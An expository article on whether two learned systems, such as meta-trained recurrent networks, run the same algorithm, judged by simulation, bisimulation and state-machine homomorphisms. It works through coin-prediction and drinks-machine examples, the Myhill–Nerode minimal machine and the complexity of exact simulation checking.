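# Testing whether two learned systems run the same algorithm with simulation relations between state machines

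## Same behaviour and same algorithm: the question and the basic concepts

Simulation is a relation from theoretical computer science between state machines, idealised devices that read inputs one at a time and keep a memory from one input to the next. One machine simulates another when every computation of the second corresponds to a computation of the first. Since 2020, machine-learning researchers have used an approximate version of simulation to compare learned systems, mostly neural networks with memory, to each other or to an algorithm people already understand. They want to know whether two systems that give the same answers also reach them in the same way.

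Two systems can give the same answers without running the same algorithm. Two sorting programs return the same ordered list even if one repeatedly swaps neighbours and the other splits the list in half. The problem is sharper for neural networks, because training corrects a network's outputs but puts few constraints on how the network computes them. A well-studied case is addition on a clock face, where 8 + 6 = 2. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that networks with similar architectures, trained on this task, learn qualitatively different algorithms, which the paper calls the Clock and the Pizza.

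Whether two systems run the same algorithm matters because it determines whether a finding about one carries over to the other. Analysing a network's internals is slow, and the result describes one network from one training run. Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, warns that such work may describe accidents of that run. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, hoped to sort very different agents into equivalence classes by the algorithm they run, so that a finding about one agent would hold for its whole class.

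A difference in algorithm can also show up later, on inputs that nobody tried. In the streaming parity task, a network reads zeros and ones and must report whether the number of ones is odd. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained recurrent networks on short sequences under many different settings. Every network fitted its training data, so their outputs on those sequences could not distinguish them. On sequences of length 100, some networks scored no better than chance and others made no errors. The failing networks had in effect built a tree with a separate internal state for each training sequence. The successful ones had merged those states into a finite set that works for sequences of any length.

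Two algorithms can differ at one level of description and match at a more abstract one. The Clock and the Pizza use different arithmetic, but *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that they are versions of the same abstract procedure. A neuron in a Pizza network that responds strongly to some number also responds strongly to numbers at a regular distance from it, such as four higher and four lower, and groups of such neurons with different spacings together determine the answer. Clock networks show the same pattern. Comparing the algorithms of two systems therefore requires choosing a level of description first, and the state machine provides one for systems with memory.

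### State machines and recurrent networks

A state machine takes an input and its current state and returns an output and a next state. Two functions and a starting state s_0 describe it completely:

y_t = f(x_t, s_{t-1})  (output)

s_t = g(x_t, s_{t-1})  (next state)

Here x_t is the input at step t, y_t is the output, and s_{t-1} is the state after the previous step. The machine has no other access to its past, so an early input can affect a late output only if its effect passes through every state in between.

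A machine of this form is called a Mealy machine, after George Mealy, who described it in 1955. The two equations don't require a finite set of states, though textbooks usually assume one. *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* (2020) allows any set of states, so its definition covers both finite automata and neural networks.

The neural networks are recurrent, meaning that part of the network's activity at one step feeds back into it at the next. The part that feeds back, a list of numbers, is the state. The functions f and g depend on the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so they change during training and are fixed once it stops. If every run also starts from the same s_0, the two equations then define a state machine whose states are points in a space of many dimensions. In the networks that Mikulik and colleagues trained to predict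 coin flips, each state is a list of 64 numbers.

The trace of a run is its sequence of alternating states and inputs, s_0 x_1 s_1 x_2 s_2 .... These machines are deterministic, so the inputs determine the trace. Comparing two machines beyond their outputs means comparing their traces.

This level of description leaves out the arithmetic a network uses to compute f and g, and the number of neurons involved. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks on parity, all of which reached 100% accuracy. They then looked for the smallest set of hidden units that carries the parity, by overwriting a set's activations with those from a different input and checking whether the output changed to match that input. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. These networks differ in mechanism but may still implement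 the same state machine, since parity requires only two states, "even so far" and "odd so far", which either two or four units can encode.

Whether two systems run the same algorithm also doesn't depend on the coordinates used to describe their states. Schiffman trained three small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the same random process and found almost no similarity between their weights. The part of each network's activity that carried out the computation lay in a different direction, nearly at right angles to the others. Yet after a suitable change of coordinates, these parts correlated at about 0.99. Comparing two networks number by number would have missed this, so the tests in this field look for a map from the states of one system to the states of the other.

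State machines are a natural model for recurrent networks but a more awkward one for transformers, which have no recurrent function g. Van Rossem and Saxe point out that this function is what lets an automaton return to a state it has already visited.

### Two machines for one coin

Predicting the flips of a coin with unknown bias is a simple task on which two machines can agree on every possible input and still work differently. We first draw the coin's probability of heads, θ, uniformly from between 0 and 1 (the Beta(1,1) distribution). The machine receives the flips one at a time, without being given θ, and after each flip it must output the probability that the next will be heads.

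Probability theory fixes the best answer. After h heads and k tails, the plausibility of each value of θ is proportional to θ^h (1 − θ)^k. The best prediction is the average of θ under these weights, which works out to

(h + 1) / (h + k + 2),

or (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). With no flips the formula gives 1/2. After one head it gives 2/3.

The counting machine stores the number of heads and the number of tails. It starts at (0, 0), adds one to the matching count at each flip and puts the new counts into the formula. The history machine stores the whole sequence of flips. At each flip it appends the result, counts the heads and tails in the sequence and applies the same formula. The table shows both machines processing heads-tails-heads (HTH) and tails-heads-heads (THH).

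| Flips so far | State of the counting machine | State of the history machine | Prediction of heads, both machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0) | empty | 1/2 |
| H | (1, 0) | H | 2/3 |
| HT | (1, 1) | HT | 1/2 |
| HTH | (2, 1) | HTH | 3/5 |
| T | (0, 1) | T | 1/3 |
| TH | (1, 1) | TH | 1/2 |
| THH | (2, 1) | THH | 3/5 |

In every row the two machines make the same prediction, and they would for a sequence of any length, so no test of behaviour can tell them apart. Internally, though, the counting machine is in the same state, (2, 1), after HTH as after THH, while the history machine is in a different state after each. By 20 flips, the counting machine can be in any of 21 states and the history machine in any of 1,048,576.

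Both machines store a sufficient statistic, which is a summary of past observations that retains everything needed to predict or act optimally. The pair of counts is sufficient, and so is the full sequence, since it discards nothing. The counts are also minimal, meaning that they retain nothing unnecessary. The correct predictions after HTH and THH are the same whatever flips follow, so a machine need not distinguish the two histories.

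Compressing further, by storing only the current prediction, would lose information the machine needs. The prediction is 1/2 before any flip and 1/2 again after one head and one tail. If the next flip is heads, the prediction should rise to 2/3 in the first case but only to 3/5 in the second, because the two earlier flips also count. A machine that merged the states (0, 0) and (1, 1) would therefore get at least one of these predictions wrong. In general, two histories may share a state only if they call for the same outputs after every possible sequence of future inputs.

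We can work out the counting machine's state from the history machine's state by counting. We cannot do the reverse, because the pair (2, 1) does not show which flip came up tails. The formal definition of simulation depends on this asymmetry.

A recurrent network could be either machine. *Reservoir Memory Machines as Neural Computers* (2020) restates the known result that recurrent networks can implement any finite-state machine, and both coin machines are finite for a fixed number of flips. The architecture therefore allows both, and which one a network becomes depends on its training.

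### What meta-training should produce

In this literature, an agent is any system that predicts or acts based on what it has observed. A Bayes-optimal agent starts with a prior that matches the true distribution of its tasks, updates it by Bayes' rule after each observation, and makes the prediction or takes the action that is best on average. The counting machine does this for the coin. To choose between two slot machines with unknown payout probabilities, the agent needs four numbers: the successes and failures of each machine. "Optimal" means best on average over all tasks, not best on every task. For example, a predictor that always answers 0.9 would predict better than the counting machine on a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, but much worse on most other coins.

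A meta-trained agent comes about differently. A programmer takes a network with memory and runs it through a great many short episodes. For the coin, each episode goes as follows:

1. The program draws a new bias θ from the prior and hides it from the network.
2. It resets the network's state to s_0.
3. The network predicts each flip, then sees the result, and incurs a loss of −log of the probability that it had given to that result.
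4. After a batch of episodes, the training algorithm changes the weights slightly so as to lower the loss.

Nobody gives the network the prior or the formula. Its weights stay fixed after training, yet it adapts to each new coin within an episode, so the adaptation must take place in its state.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, argued in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) that fully meta-trained agents behave Bayes-optimally by tracking sufficient statistics in their memory state. The counting machine is one of their illustrations.

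The argument about behaviour starts from the loss. Take some history of flips, and let p be the proportion of heads on the next flip among all episodes that begin with this history. If the network predicts q, its average loss at that point is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

and this is smallest when q = p. But p is exactly the Bayes-optimal prediction, since it averages over all the coins that could have produced the history, each in proportion to its plausibility. By sampling coins and flips, the training program estimates the very quantity that a Bayes-optimal agent minimises. A network that reaches the minimum must therefore output (heads + 1) / (flips + 2), although it never carried out an explicit calculation with the prior.

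The claim about memory follows from the form of the state machine. If two histories lead the network into the same state, equal inputs will produce equal outputs from then on. If the correct predictions after the two histories ever differ for the same future inputs, the network will be wrong about at least one of them and so won't have reached the minimum. An optimal network must therefore be in different states after any two histories whose correct predictions could differ in this way, which is what it means for its state to be a sufficient statistic.

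The reasoning is sound if, as Ortega and colleagues assume, training reaches the optimum and the network can represent it. Real training stops short of the optimum, and a network whose outputs are nearly optimal might still fail to distinguish some histories that it should.

They also acknowledge that the procedure does not force the statistic to be minimal, which matters more for the question of a shared algorithm. The loss depends only on outputs, so the history machine scores exactly as well as the counting machine. The argument therefore rules out networks with too few states but not those with too many. In its weak sense, the claim is then true of any perfect predictor, even one that just records everything. Mikulik and colleagues took the claim in a stronger sense, that a meta-trained agent carries out Bayesian updates internally, and designed their 2020 experiment to check whether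 the agent's states correspond to those of a Bayes-optimal agent.

There was reason to doubt an exact match. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, sometimes merges states on its own. In van Rossem and Saxe's parity experiments, all 103,460 pairs of states that merged were pairs that did not need to be separate, but many other such pairs never merged. A network that had learned parity perfectly, for sequences of any length, still had far more than the two states the task requires, so it falls somewhere between the counting machine and the history machine.

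## Simulation and bisimulation, as defined from 1971

A trained network may keep more information about its past than its task requires, so comparing algorithms requires a rule for when machines with different memories carry out the same computation. Computer scientists have worked on such rules since about 1970. One form lets a state in one machine correspond to several states in the other, while a stricter form requires a function from states to states. The two forms give different results for the coin machines.

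### Milner's programs and Park's automata

Robin Milner, a British computer scientist then working in Swansea, began with the observation that programmers often store data in an unnatural form to save time or space, while still thinking about it in the natural form. A theorem-prover, for instance, works with sets of formulae, but its programmer may store them as strings because the most frequent operations run faster on strings. In a handwritten memo of 1970, made public in the blog post *where simulation came from* (2025), Milner set out to define exactly how the program someone writes simulates an ideal one that exists only in the programmer's head.

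One program in the memo replaces every occurrence of a character in a text with another text, so that "foo" becomes "fbarbar" when "bar" replaces each "o". Proving the program correct is awkward if it handles bare arrays of characters, and much easier if it handles strings. Milner hoped for a mapping from the states of the array program to the states of an imagined string program, with the steps of the two programs corresponding. Given such a mapping, a proof that the string program is correct also covers the array program. Engineers still verify software this way, including the seL4 operating-system kernel.

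A year later, Milner (1971), in *An Algebraic Definition of Simulation Between Programs*, also used simulation to classify programs. The relation is a quasi-ordering, meaning that every program simulates itself, and if A simulates B and B simulates C, then A simulates C. Programs that simulate each other therefore form equivalence classes. A program's class does not depend on how it controls the sequence of its steps or represents its data. Milner described the classes as "approximations to the algorithms" that their members express, so he was already looking for a way to define when programs share an algorithm.

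He also promoted a way of proving simulation in which the prover writes down all pairs of corresponding states and checks each pair separately, one step ahead. This avoids reasoning about whole runs, some of which may never end. The computer scientist Davide Sangiorgi, in a history that the blog post quotes, considers this method perhaps the most important contribution of these papers.

Bisimulation came ten years later, from the study of concurrency, where several processes run side by side. Milner had moved into this field because he found automata theory inadequate. In a 2003 interview quoted in *Robin Milner, 1934-2010* (Jeffrey, 2011), he explained that it "hadn't said what it was for two automata to interact with each other". In 1981, David Park's *Concurrency and Automata on Infinite Sequences* addressed fairness, the guarantee that no process waits forever for its turn. In his example,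 one process keeps adding 1 to y while x is true, and another process sets x to false. Under fairness the program always stops, but the final value of y has no upper limit.

Park described such programs with automata that accept infinite sequences, and he wanted a way to prove that two automata accept the same sequences. He took Milner's simulation and required a single relation between states to be a simulation in both directions. Such a relation is called a bisimulation, and bisimulation became the usual standard of behavioural equality for concurrent processes.

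### The relational definition and its game

The usual setting is a labelled transition system. It has a set of states, a starting state, a set of labels for actions, and transitions, each of which leads from one state to another under some label. A state may have several transitions with the same label, or none. Groote and Martens (2024), in *A Quadratic Lower Bound for Simulation*, give the definition in its modern form. A relation R between states is a simulation if the following holds for every pair (s, t) in R:

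if s has a transition to s′ under label a, then t has a transition under a to some t′ with (s′, t′) in R.

A system M simulates a system N if a simulation relation links the starting state of N to the starting state of M. A simulation R is a bisimulation if the reversed relation, made up of the pairs (t, s) for each (s, t) in R, is also a simulation.

The definition can also be read as a game between two players, an attacker and a defender. They put one token on the starting state of N and another on the starting state of M. In each round, the attacker moves the token in N along a transition, and the defender must move the token in M along a transition with the same label. The attacker wins if the defender has no such move, and the defender wins if the attacker gets stuck or the game never ends. M simulates N exactly when the defender has a winning strategy. In the game for bisimulation,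 the attacker may move either token in each round, and the defender must respond with the other one.

Two drinks machines show why it matters which player moves in which machine. The ordinary machine takes a coin and then lets the customer choose tea or coffee. The faulty machine unpredictably enters a state that serves only tea or a state that serves only coffee as it takes the coin. Both machines allow the same sequences of actions, coin-tea and coin-coffee, but the faulty machine does not simulate the ordinary one. The attacker can win by inserting a coin in the ordinary machine, letting the defender put the faulty machine into one of its two states, and then choosing from the ordinary machine the drink that this state does not serve.

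Bisimulation can distinguish machines that simulate each other. Suppose a half-faulty machine, after the coin, goes either into a state that serves both drinks or into one that serves only tea. It and the ordinary machine simulate each other, since the defender can always move to a state that serves both drinks. But they are not bisimilar. The attacker moves the half-faulty machine into its tea-only state, and the defender must move the ordinary machine into a state that serves both drinks. The attacker then switches tokens and takes coffee from the ordinary machine, which the defender cannot match from the tea-only state.

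All of these distinctions depend on nondeterminism, where a label can lead to more than one state. In a deterministic system the defender never has a choice. Park proved that one deterministic automaton simulates another exactly when it accepts every sequence the other accepts, and that a bisimulation exists between them exactly when they accept the same sequences. Groote and Martens note that mutual simulation and bisimulation coincide on deterministic systems.

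### Why the relational form cannot see inside a deterministic machine

The state machines in this field are deterministic and accept every input in every state. To treat one as a labelled transition system, we label each transition with its input and output. For example, when the coin machines read a first head, their transition has the label (H, 2/3). For such machines, the relational definition reduces to comparing outputs.

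Suppose first that N and M return the same outputs on every input sequence. We link a state s of N to a state t of M whenever some input sequence leads N to s and M to t. The empty sequence links the two starting states. Take any linked pair, reached by some sequence u, and any next input x. Both machines return the same output on x because they agree on the sequence u followed by x. That sequence leads to both of their next states, so those states are also linked. The relation is therefore a simulation. The same argument works with N and M swapped, so the relation is also a bisimulation.

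Conversely, suppose a simulation links the starting states. Whatever input N reads, M must have a transition with the same input and the same output. M has only one transition for that input, so the outputs agree on this step. The next states are also linked, so the same argument applies to every later input.

For the coin, this construction links the state (2, 1) of the counting machine to three states of the history machine (HHT, HTH and THH). The relation satisfies the definition in both directions, and a similar relation would link the counting machine to any other perfect predictor, however much useless information that predictor stored. A relational test of two deterministic systems therefore shows that they behave alike but not how they do it.

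### The functional definition

Mikulik and colleagues used a stricter definition. In their version a machine M simulates a machine N, written N ≤ M, if there is a function φ that assigns to each state of N one state of M and meets two conditions:

- Transitions: for every trace s_0 x_1 s_1 ... x_T s_T of N, the sequence φ(s_0) x_1 φ(s_1) ... x_T φ(s_T) is a trace of M.
- Outputs: for every state s of N and every input x, N returns the same output for x in state s as M returns for x in state φ(s).

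Since a trace begins at the starting state, φ must send the starting state of N to the starting state of M. For a single step, the transition condition becomes

φ(g_N(x, s)) = g_M(x, φ(s)),

where g_N and g_M are the next-state functions of the two machines. We may let N take a step and then translate its new state, or translate the old state and let M take the step, and we arrive at the same place.

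This definition is close to an older one from automata theory, the homomorphism between machines, which is a map that preserves transitions and outputs. Lynch and Vaandrager (1995), in *Forward and Backward Simulations*, a survey of simulation methods, liken their functional form, the "refinement", to these homomorphisms. Automata theory and concurrency research have had little contact, according to the computer scientist Victor Yodaiken. Yodaiken (2022), in *Process algebra and automata theory*, complains that the concurrency literature leaves out machine homomorphisms, minimisation and Mealy machines. Yodaiken (2026), in *Standard Automata Theory and Process Algebra*, argues that the supposed limits of automata theory are mostly accidents of its history. Whether or not he is right about concurrency, the older theory is more useful here because its results make the functional definition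 informative.

The direction of "simulates" differs between papers. In Milner's memo, the real program simulates the ideal one, and the mapping goes from the real program to the ideal one. Park likewise writes that one automaton simulates another when the second can match the first's moves. Mikulik and colleagues reverse the verb, so that the simulating machine is the one the map leads into. In their usage, the counting machine simulates the history machine despite having less memory, because the definition requires only that we can read every computation of the history machine as a computation of the counting machine.

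The functional definition leaves no freedom in the choice of φ. Write N[u] for the state that N reaches after the input sequence u, and M[u] for the state that M reaches. The map sends one starting state to the other, and each further input preserves the match, so φ(N[u]) = M[u] for every u. (States that no input sequence reaches play no part in any run, and we leave them out from here on.) A suitable map therefore exists exactly when two things are true:

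- N and M return the same outputs on every input sequence.
- Whenever N[u] = N[v], also M[u] = M[v].

The relational definition lacks the requirement on states. Under that requirement, N must separate every pair of histories that M separates. If N merged two histories that M keeps apart, φ would have to map a single state of N to two states of M.

### Every machine maps onto the minimal machine

Every behaviour has a machine with the fewest possible states, and every other machine with that behaviour maps onto it. The construction comes from the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a late-1950s result about automata that accept or reject strings. For machines with outputs, it works as follows.

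1. Call two input histories u and v equivalent if every possible continuation produces the same outputs after u as after v. Write [u] for the class of all histories equivalent to u.
2. Build a machine with one state for each class. On input x it moves from [u] to [ux], where ux is the history u followed by x, and it returns the output that the behaviour prescribes for x after u. It doesn't matter which member of the class we pick, because if u and v are equivalent, then so are ux and vx.
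3. Take any machine N with this behaviour and set φ(N[u]) = [u]. This assigns only one class to each state. If N[u] = N[v], then N returns the same outputs from that point on, whatever follows, so u and v are equivalent and [u] = [v].
4. Check the conditions. On input x, N moves from N[u] to N[ux], and φ sends these two states to [u] and [ux], which is a transition of the new machine. The outputs agree by construction.

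The map φ reaches every class, so N must have at least as many states as there are classes. The new machine is therefore minimal.

The counting machine is the minimal machine for the coin. We have seen that it merges histories with equal counts, and we now show that no perfect predictor can merge more. After h heads and k tails, the probability of tails is (k + 1)/(h + k + 2). Its reciprocal, (h + k + 2)/(k + 1), rises by 1/(k + 1) with each further head. If a perfect predictor reads two more heads and makes a prediction after each, we can calculate k from the rise in the reciprocal, and then h from either prediction. So any two histories with different counts have a continuation that distinguishes them.

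The table gives the map from the history machine to the counting machine for all sequences of up to three flips. The last column is for another machine, which the next derivation uses.

| States of the history machine | State of the counting machine | State of the estimating machine |
|---|---|---|
| empty | (0, 0) | (1/2, 0) |
| H | (1, 0) | (2/3, 1) |
| T | (0, 1) | (1/3, 1) |
| HH | (2, 0) | (3/4, 2) |
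| HT, TH | (1, 1) | (1/2, 2) |
| TT | (0, 2) | (1/4, 2) |
| HHH | (3, 0) | (4/5, 3) |
| HHT, HTH, THH | (2, 1) | (3/5, 3) |
| HTT, THT, TTH | (1, 2) | (2/5, 3) |
| TTT | (0, 3) | (1/5, 3) |

We can check the transition condition on any row. For example, a head takes the history machine from HT to HTH. The map sends HT to (1, 1), and a head takes the counting machine from (1, 1) to (2, 1), which is where the map sends HTH. For the output condition, if the counts are h and k and the next flip is a head, both machines return (h + 2)/(h + k + 3).

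This result limits what a comparison with a Bayes-optimal agent can show. If the reference agent is a minimal machine, as the counting machine is, a map from the network's states to the reference states exists whenever the network's outputs are perfect. Finding an exact map would therefore add nothing to a test of behaviour. Evidence about the network's internal organisation has to come from a map in the opposite direction, or from restricting the kind of map allowed.

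### Maps in both directions make two machines the same up to names

Suppose now that φ maps N into M and ψ maps M into N, and that both meet the two conditions. Take any state of N that some input sequence u reaches. We know that φ(N[u]) = M[u] and that ψ(M[u]) = N[u]. Applying φ and then ψ therefore gives

ψ(φ(N[u])) = ψ(M[u]) = N[u],

which is the state we started from. The same calculation works if we start in M. Each map undoes the other, so the reachable states of N and M correspond one to one. The correspondence also preserves transitions and outputs, which makes the machines isomorphic: they are the same machine with different names for its states.

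The starting states carry the whole argument, because the equation φ(N[u]) = M[u] begins from them and moves forward one input at a time.

For example, another machine stores its current estimate p of the probability of heads and the number n of flips so far, without counting heads or tails separately. It starts at (1/2, 0). When it reads a head, it raises p by (1 − p)/(n + 3), and when it reads a tail, it lowers p by p/(n + 3). After either update, it adds one to n. On the sequence HTH, its estimate goes from 1/2 to 2/3, back to 1/2, and then to 3/5, matching the counting machine's predictions.

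The last two columns of the table correspond row by row. We convert counts to estimates with p = (h + 1)/(h + k + 2) and n = h + k, and convert back with h = p(n + 2) − 1 and k = n − h. For example, the state (2, 1) becomes (3/5, 3), which converts back to h = 3/5 × 5 − 1 = 2 and k = 3 − 2 = 1. The counting machine and the estimating machine therefore simulate each other, so by the functional definition they run the same algorithm.

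Mikulik and colleagues call two machines "computationally equivalent" when each simulates the other. This amounts to isomorphism under the functional definition, but under the relational definition it would mean only that the two machines have the same outputs. A report that two systems simulate each other is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

### Surplus memory breaks one direction

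Let N be a machine that stores more than it needs. Then there are two histories u and v after which the correct outputs are the same under every continuation, but which leave N in different states. We already have a map from N onto the minimal machine. A map ψ in the other direction would have to send the class [u] to N[u] and the class [v] to N[v]. No such function exists, because [u] = [v] but N[u] ≠ N[v]. A machine with surplus memory therefore passes only in the direction from itself to the minimal machine.

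No ψ works for the coin machines after two flips, because it would have to send (1, 1) to HT when the flips are HT and to TH when they are TH. For up to three flips, the table has 15 histories but only 10 pairs of counts, so every ψ gets at least five histories wrong. Mikulik and colleagues, who use the same example with HTH and THH, call this a "failure of injectivity". The term refers to the map from histories to counts, which exists but cannot be reversed because it sends several histories to the same pair.

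Only the transition condition fails here. Let ψ map each pair of counts to the sequence that has all its heads first, so that (1, 1) goes to HT and (2, 1) goes to HHT. The history machine predicts correctly from each of these states, and the output condition holds. When the machines read a tail and then a head, the counting machine goes through (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which ψ maps to the empty sequence, T and HT. But the history machine goes from T to TH, not HT. An exact test that compared only outputs after the mapping would not detect the history machine's surplus memory.

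The result concerns comparisons with the minimal machine. If two machines both store more than they need, neither may simulate the other. Suppose two machines store the counts, but one also stores the first flip and the other the last. Both predict perfectly, so they agree on every output. The first-flip machine merges HHT and HTH but keeps HTH and THH apart, while the last-flip machine does the reverse. Neither therefore simulates the other.

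The history machine is at the opposite extreme from the minimal machine. Its state is a complete record of the run, so exactly one run leads to each state. Lynch and Vaandrager prove that any automaton with this property maps, by a function, into any deterministic automaton that allows all the first automaton's sequences of actions. Every machine with the same behaviour therefore simulates the history machine, and the minimal machine simulates all of them. Under the functional definition, every perfect predictor lies between these two extremes, depending on which histories it merges.

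Lynch and Vaandrager also show that a relational simulation of one automaton by another exists exactly when we can add "history variables" to the first automaton and then find a function from the enlarged automaton to the other. History variables, often used to prove parallel programs correct, record past events without affecting what the program does. In the coin example, we would add a record of all flips to the counting machine, which would then map into the history machine. The relational definition therefore allows the extra memory that we want to detect.

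Lynch and Vaandrager also define backward simulation, which helps explain why the functional form does detect the difference between the two machines. In an ordinary simulation, if two states correspond, any step out of one can be matched by a step out of the other. In a backward simulation, any step into one must be matched by a step into the other. For automata with no unreachable states, Lynch and Vaandrager prove that every backward simulation into a deterministic automaton is a function that meets the functional definition, and that the converse also holds. The states (1, 1) and TH have the same future, but the counting machine can enter (1, 1) from (1, 0) by reading a tail, while the history machine can enter TH only by reading a head. A functional test therefore compares which pasts lead to a state as well as what follows from it.

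### What this notion of "same algorithm" ignores

Like any comparison of state machines, the functional definition leaves out how a machine computes its next state. The counting machine adds one to a number, and the estimating machine moves an average by a shrinking amount. A programmer might well consider these different algorithms, one for counting and one for incremental learning. Isomorphism treats them as the same, just as it would treat counting in binary and counting in tally marks as the same. Milner intended something close to this when he abstracted from the presentation of data.

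The definition also does not limit how much computation φ may perform. It allows a map that only relabels states as well as one that carries out a long calculation. For example, the map from the history machine to the counting machine has to go through a stored sequence and count it, however long the sequence is.

We choose what counts as one step before we compare two machines. If one step takes in a whole list and returns it sorted, then a program that sorts by swapping neighbours and one that sorts by splitting the list are the same state machine, with a single state. They become different machines only if we treat each comparison or swap as a separate transition. For recurrent networks, the usual choice is one transition per input, so the comparison leaves out any difference in the work done between two inputs.

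Differences in speed cause the opposite problem. The definition that Mikulik and colleagues use matches the machines one step at a time, so a machine that pauses for an extra step before each update does not match one that updates at once, even if they otherwise pass through the same states. Stuttering bisimulation lets one transition correspond to a finite series of transitions in the other machine, provided that the states along the way still correspond to the state before the transition. It can therefore match a slow machine with a fast one, but it ignores how many steps each takes.

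## Why exact checking is out of reach for trained networks

A short program can decide whether one deterministic machine simulates another if both are small enough to write out in full. The program is of little use for most trained networks because it must visit every state, and these networks have far too many. Some methods avoid listing the states, but they have theoretical limits.

### Checking small machines in lockstep

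Suppose we have both machines as tables that give the output and the next state for every state and input. The starting states must correspond, and this fixes every later correspondence. A program can therefore run the machines side by side and record the state map φ from N to M as it goes:

1. Set φ(s_0) to the starting state of M, and put s_0 on a to-do list.
2. Take a state s off the list. For each input x, look up what N does in state s and what M does in state φ(s).
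3. If the outputs differ, stop. M does not simulate N.
4. Otherwise, let s′ be the next state of N and t′ the next state of M. If s′ has no image yet, set φ(s′) = t′ and add s′ to the list. If s′ already has an image other than t′, stop. M does not simulate N.
5. If the list runs out, φ is a valid state map and M simulates N.

If the check fails, no valid map exists, because φ was the only candidate. Each state of N enters the list only once, so the number of steps is at most the number of states of N times the number of inputs. If φ also sends different states to different states, we can reverse it, and the machines simulate each other.

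For example, to check whether the history machine simulates the counting machine, the program pairs (0, 0) with the empty sequence, (1, 0) with H and (0, 1) with T. From (1, 0), it pairs (2, 0) with HH and (1, 1) with HT. The fifth transition it checks takes the counting machine from (0, 1) to (1, 1) and the history machine from T to TH. The check fails because (1, 1) is already paired with HT and can't also be paired with TH.

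The check succeeds in the opposite direction, but only after the program has gone through every state of the history machine. The table shows how the number of states in each machine grows with the number of flips, counting the states for all shorter sequences.

| Maximum number of flips | States of the counting machine | States of the history machine |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 15 |
| 10 | 66 | 2,047 |
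| 20 | 231 | 2,097,151 |
| 40 | 861 | about 2.2 trillion |

### General transition systems

In a general transition system, a state can have several transitions with the same label, so the label no longer determines which states to pair. *The Complexity of Simulation and Matrix Multiplication* (Cairo and Rizzi, 2018) describes the usual algorithms, which start with all pairs of states and repeatedly remove any pair (s, t) in which s has a transition that t cannot match using the remaining pairs. The pairs left at the end form the largest simulation relation.

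For the drinks machines, the algorithm first removes the two pairs that link the ordinary machine's state after the coin to the faulty machine's tea-only and coffee-only states. It then has to remove the pair of starting states, because a coin takes the faulty machine into one of those two states.

Monika Henzinger, Thomas Henzinger and Peter Kopke published the best-known algorithm of this kind in 1995. Its running time is proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions, according to *Foundation for a Series of Efficient Simulation Algorithms* (Cécé, 2017). It also needs memory for every pair of states. For two machines with 2,097,151 states each, even one bit per pair would take about 550 gigabytes, whereas the lockstep check stores one entry per state. Later algorithms save time and memory by grouping states that simulate each other, but they gain little if few states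 do.

Using many processors probably doesn't help much in the worst case. Checking simulation between finite systems is P-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. Most computer scientists believe such problems have no efficient parallel algorithm. *Behavioural Equivalences on Finite-State Systems are ptime-hard* (Sawa and Jančar) proves that the problem is this hard even for systems without loops. But *The Complexity of Bisimulation and Simulation on Finite Systems* (Ganardi, Göller and Lohrey, 2018) shows that comparing a tree with a loop-free system has an efficient parallel algorithm. The history machine and the counting machine fit this case, because the history machine is a tree, since each state has only one way in, and the counting machine has no loops.

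### Groote and Martens's quadratic lower bound

Could a cleverer algorithm decide simulation in much less than quadratic time? Groote and Martens showed that it would refute the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about logical formulas. An example of such a formula is

(x_1 or not x_2) and (not x_1 or x_2),

which has two variables and two clauses. The task is to decide whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. With n variables there are 2^n assignments to try. The hypothesis is that no algorithm does substantially better on all formulas: for any δ < 1, a running time of 2^(δn) is impossible.

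The proof turns a formula with n variables and m clauses into two deterministic automata that read the same string of n + m bits. The first n bits give the variables' values. Each of the last m bits assigns one clause to an automaton, with 0 for the first and 1 for the second. The first automaton uses only the first half of the variables and accepts if their values satisfy all the clauses marked 0. The second does the same with the other half of the variables and the clauses marked 1.

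The two automata accept a common string exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. In the example, they both accept 1101. The first two bits make x_1 and x_2 true. The third bit has the first automaton check the first clause, which x_1 satisfies, and the fourth has the second automaton check the second clause, which x_2 satisfies. Each automaton stores only half of the assignment, so it needs at most m·n·2^(n/2) states.

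Groote and Martens then express the question as one about simulation. The automata have no accepted string in common exactly when the second rejects every string that the first accepts. If they swap the accepting and rejecting states of the second automaton, this becomes the question of whether the swapped automaton accepts every string that the first accepts. Transition systems have no accepting states, so they add an extra action that is available only in the states that were accepting. The swapped system then simulates the first exactly when the original automata have no accepted string in common.

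Suppose an algorithm could decide simulation between deterministic systems with N states in time N^(2−ε), for some ε > 0. Leaving aside the factors m and n, it would decide whether the formula is satisfiable in time

(2^(n/2))^(2−ε) = 2^(n(1−ε/2)),

which contradicts the hypothesis.

Deciding whether two deterministic systems simulate each other is easier than deciding whether one simulates the other. Groote and Martens point out that methods from the 1970s can check mutual simulation on these systems in almost linear time. The method of John Hopcroft and Richard Karp merges two states into one class as soon as they have to be equivalent. Each merger reduces the number of classes by one, so the number of mergers cannot exceed the number of states. One-way simulation does not allow this merging, because a state t may simulate a state s and also do things that s cannot. A single nondeterministic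 choice is enough to make mutual simulation as hard as the one-way problem.

The quadratic bound does not apply to the state machines in this field, because its hard cases depend on an action that is available only in some states. The machines here accept every input in every state, so one-way simulation in the relational sense means that their outputs are identical. The almost linear method can therefore check whether the relational definition holds, and the lockstep check can do the same for the functional one. Both are fast relative to the number of states, but exact checking is still impractical because trained networks have too many states.

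### Machines described by components or programs

Engineers usually describe a machine with a program or as a set of components that run side by side. They rarely write it out as a table, which can be exponentially larger than the description. Thirty components with two states each have about a billion joint states, and each additional component doubles that number.

*The State Explosion Problem from Trace to Bisimulation Equivalence* (Laroussinie and Schnoebelen) proves that checking simulation and checking bisimulation are both EXPTIME-hard for machines described in this way, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. No polynomial-time algorithm exists for such problems, and unlike the quadratic bound, this does not depend on a conjecture.

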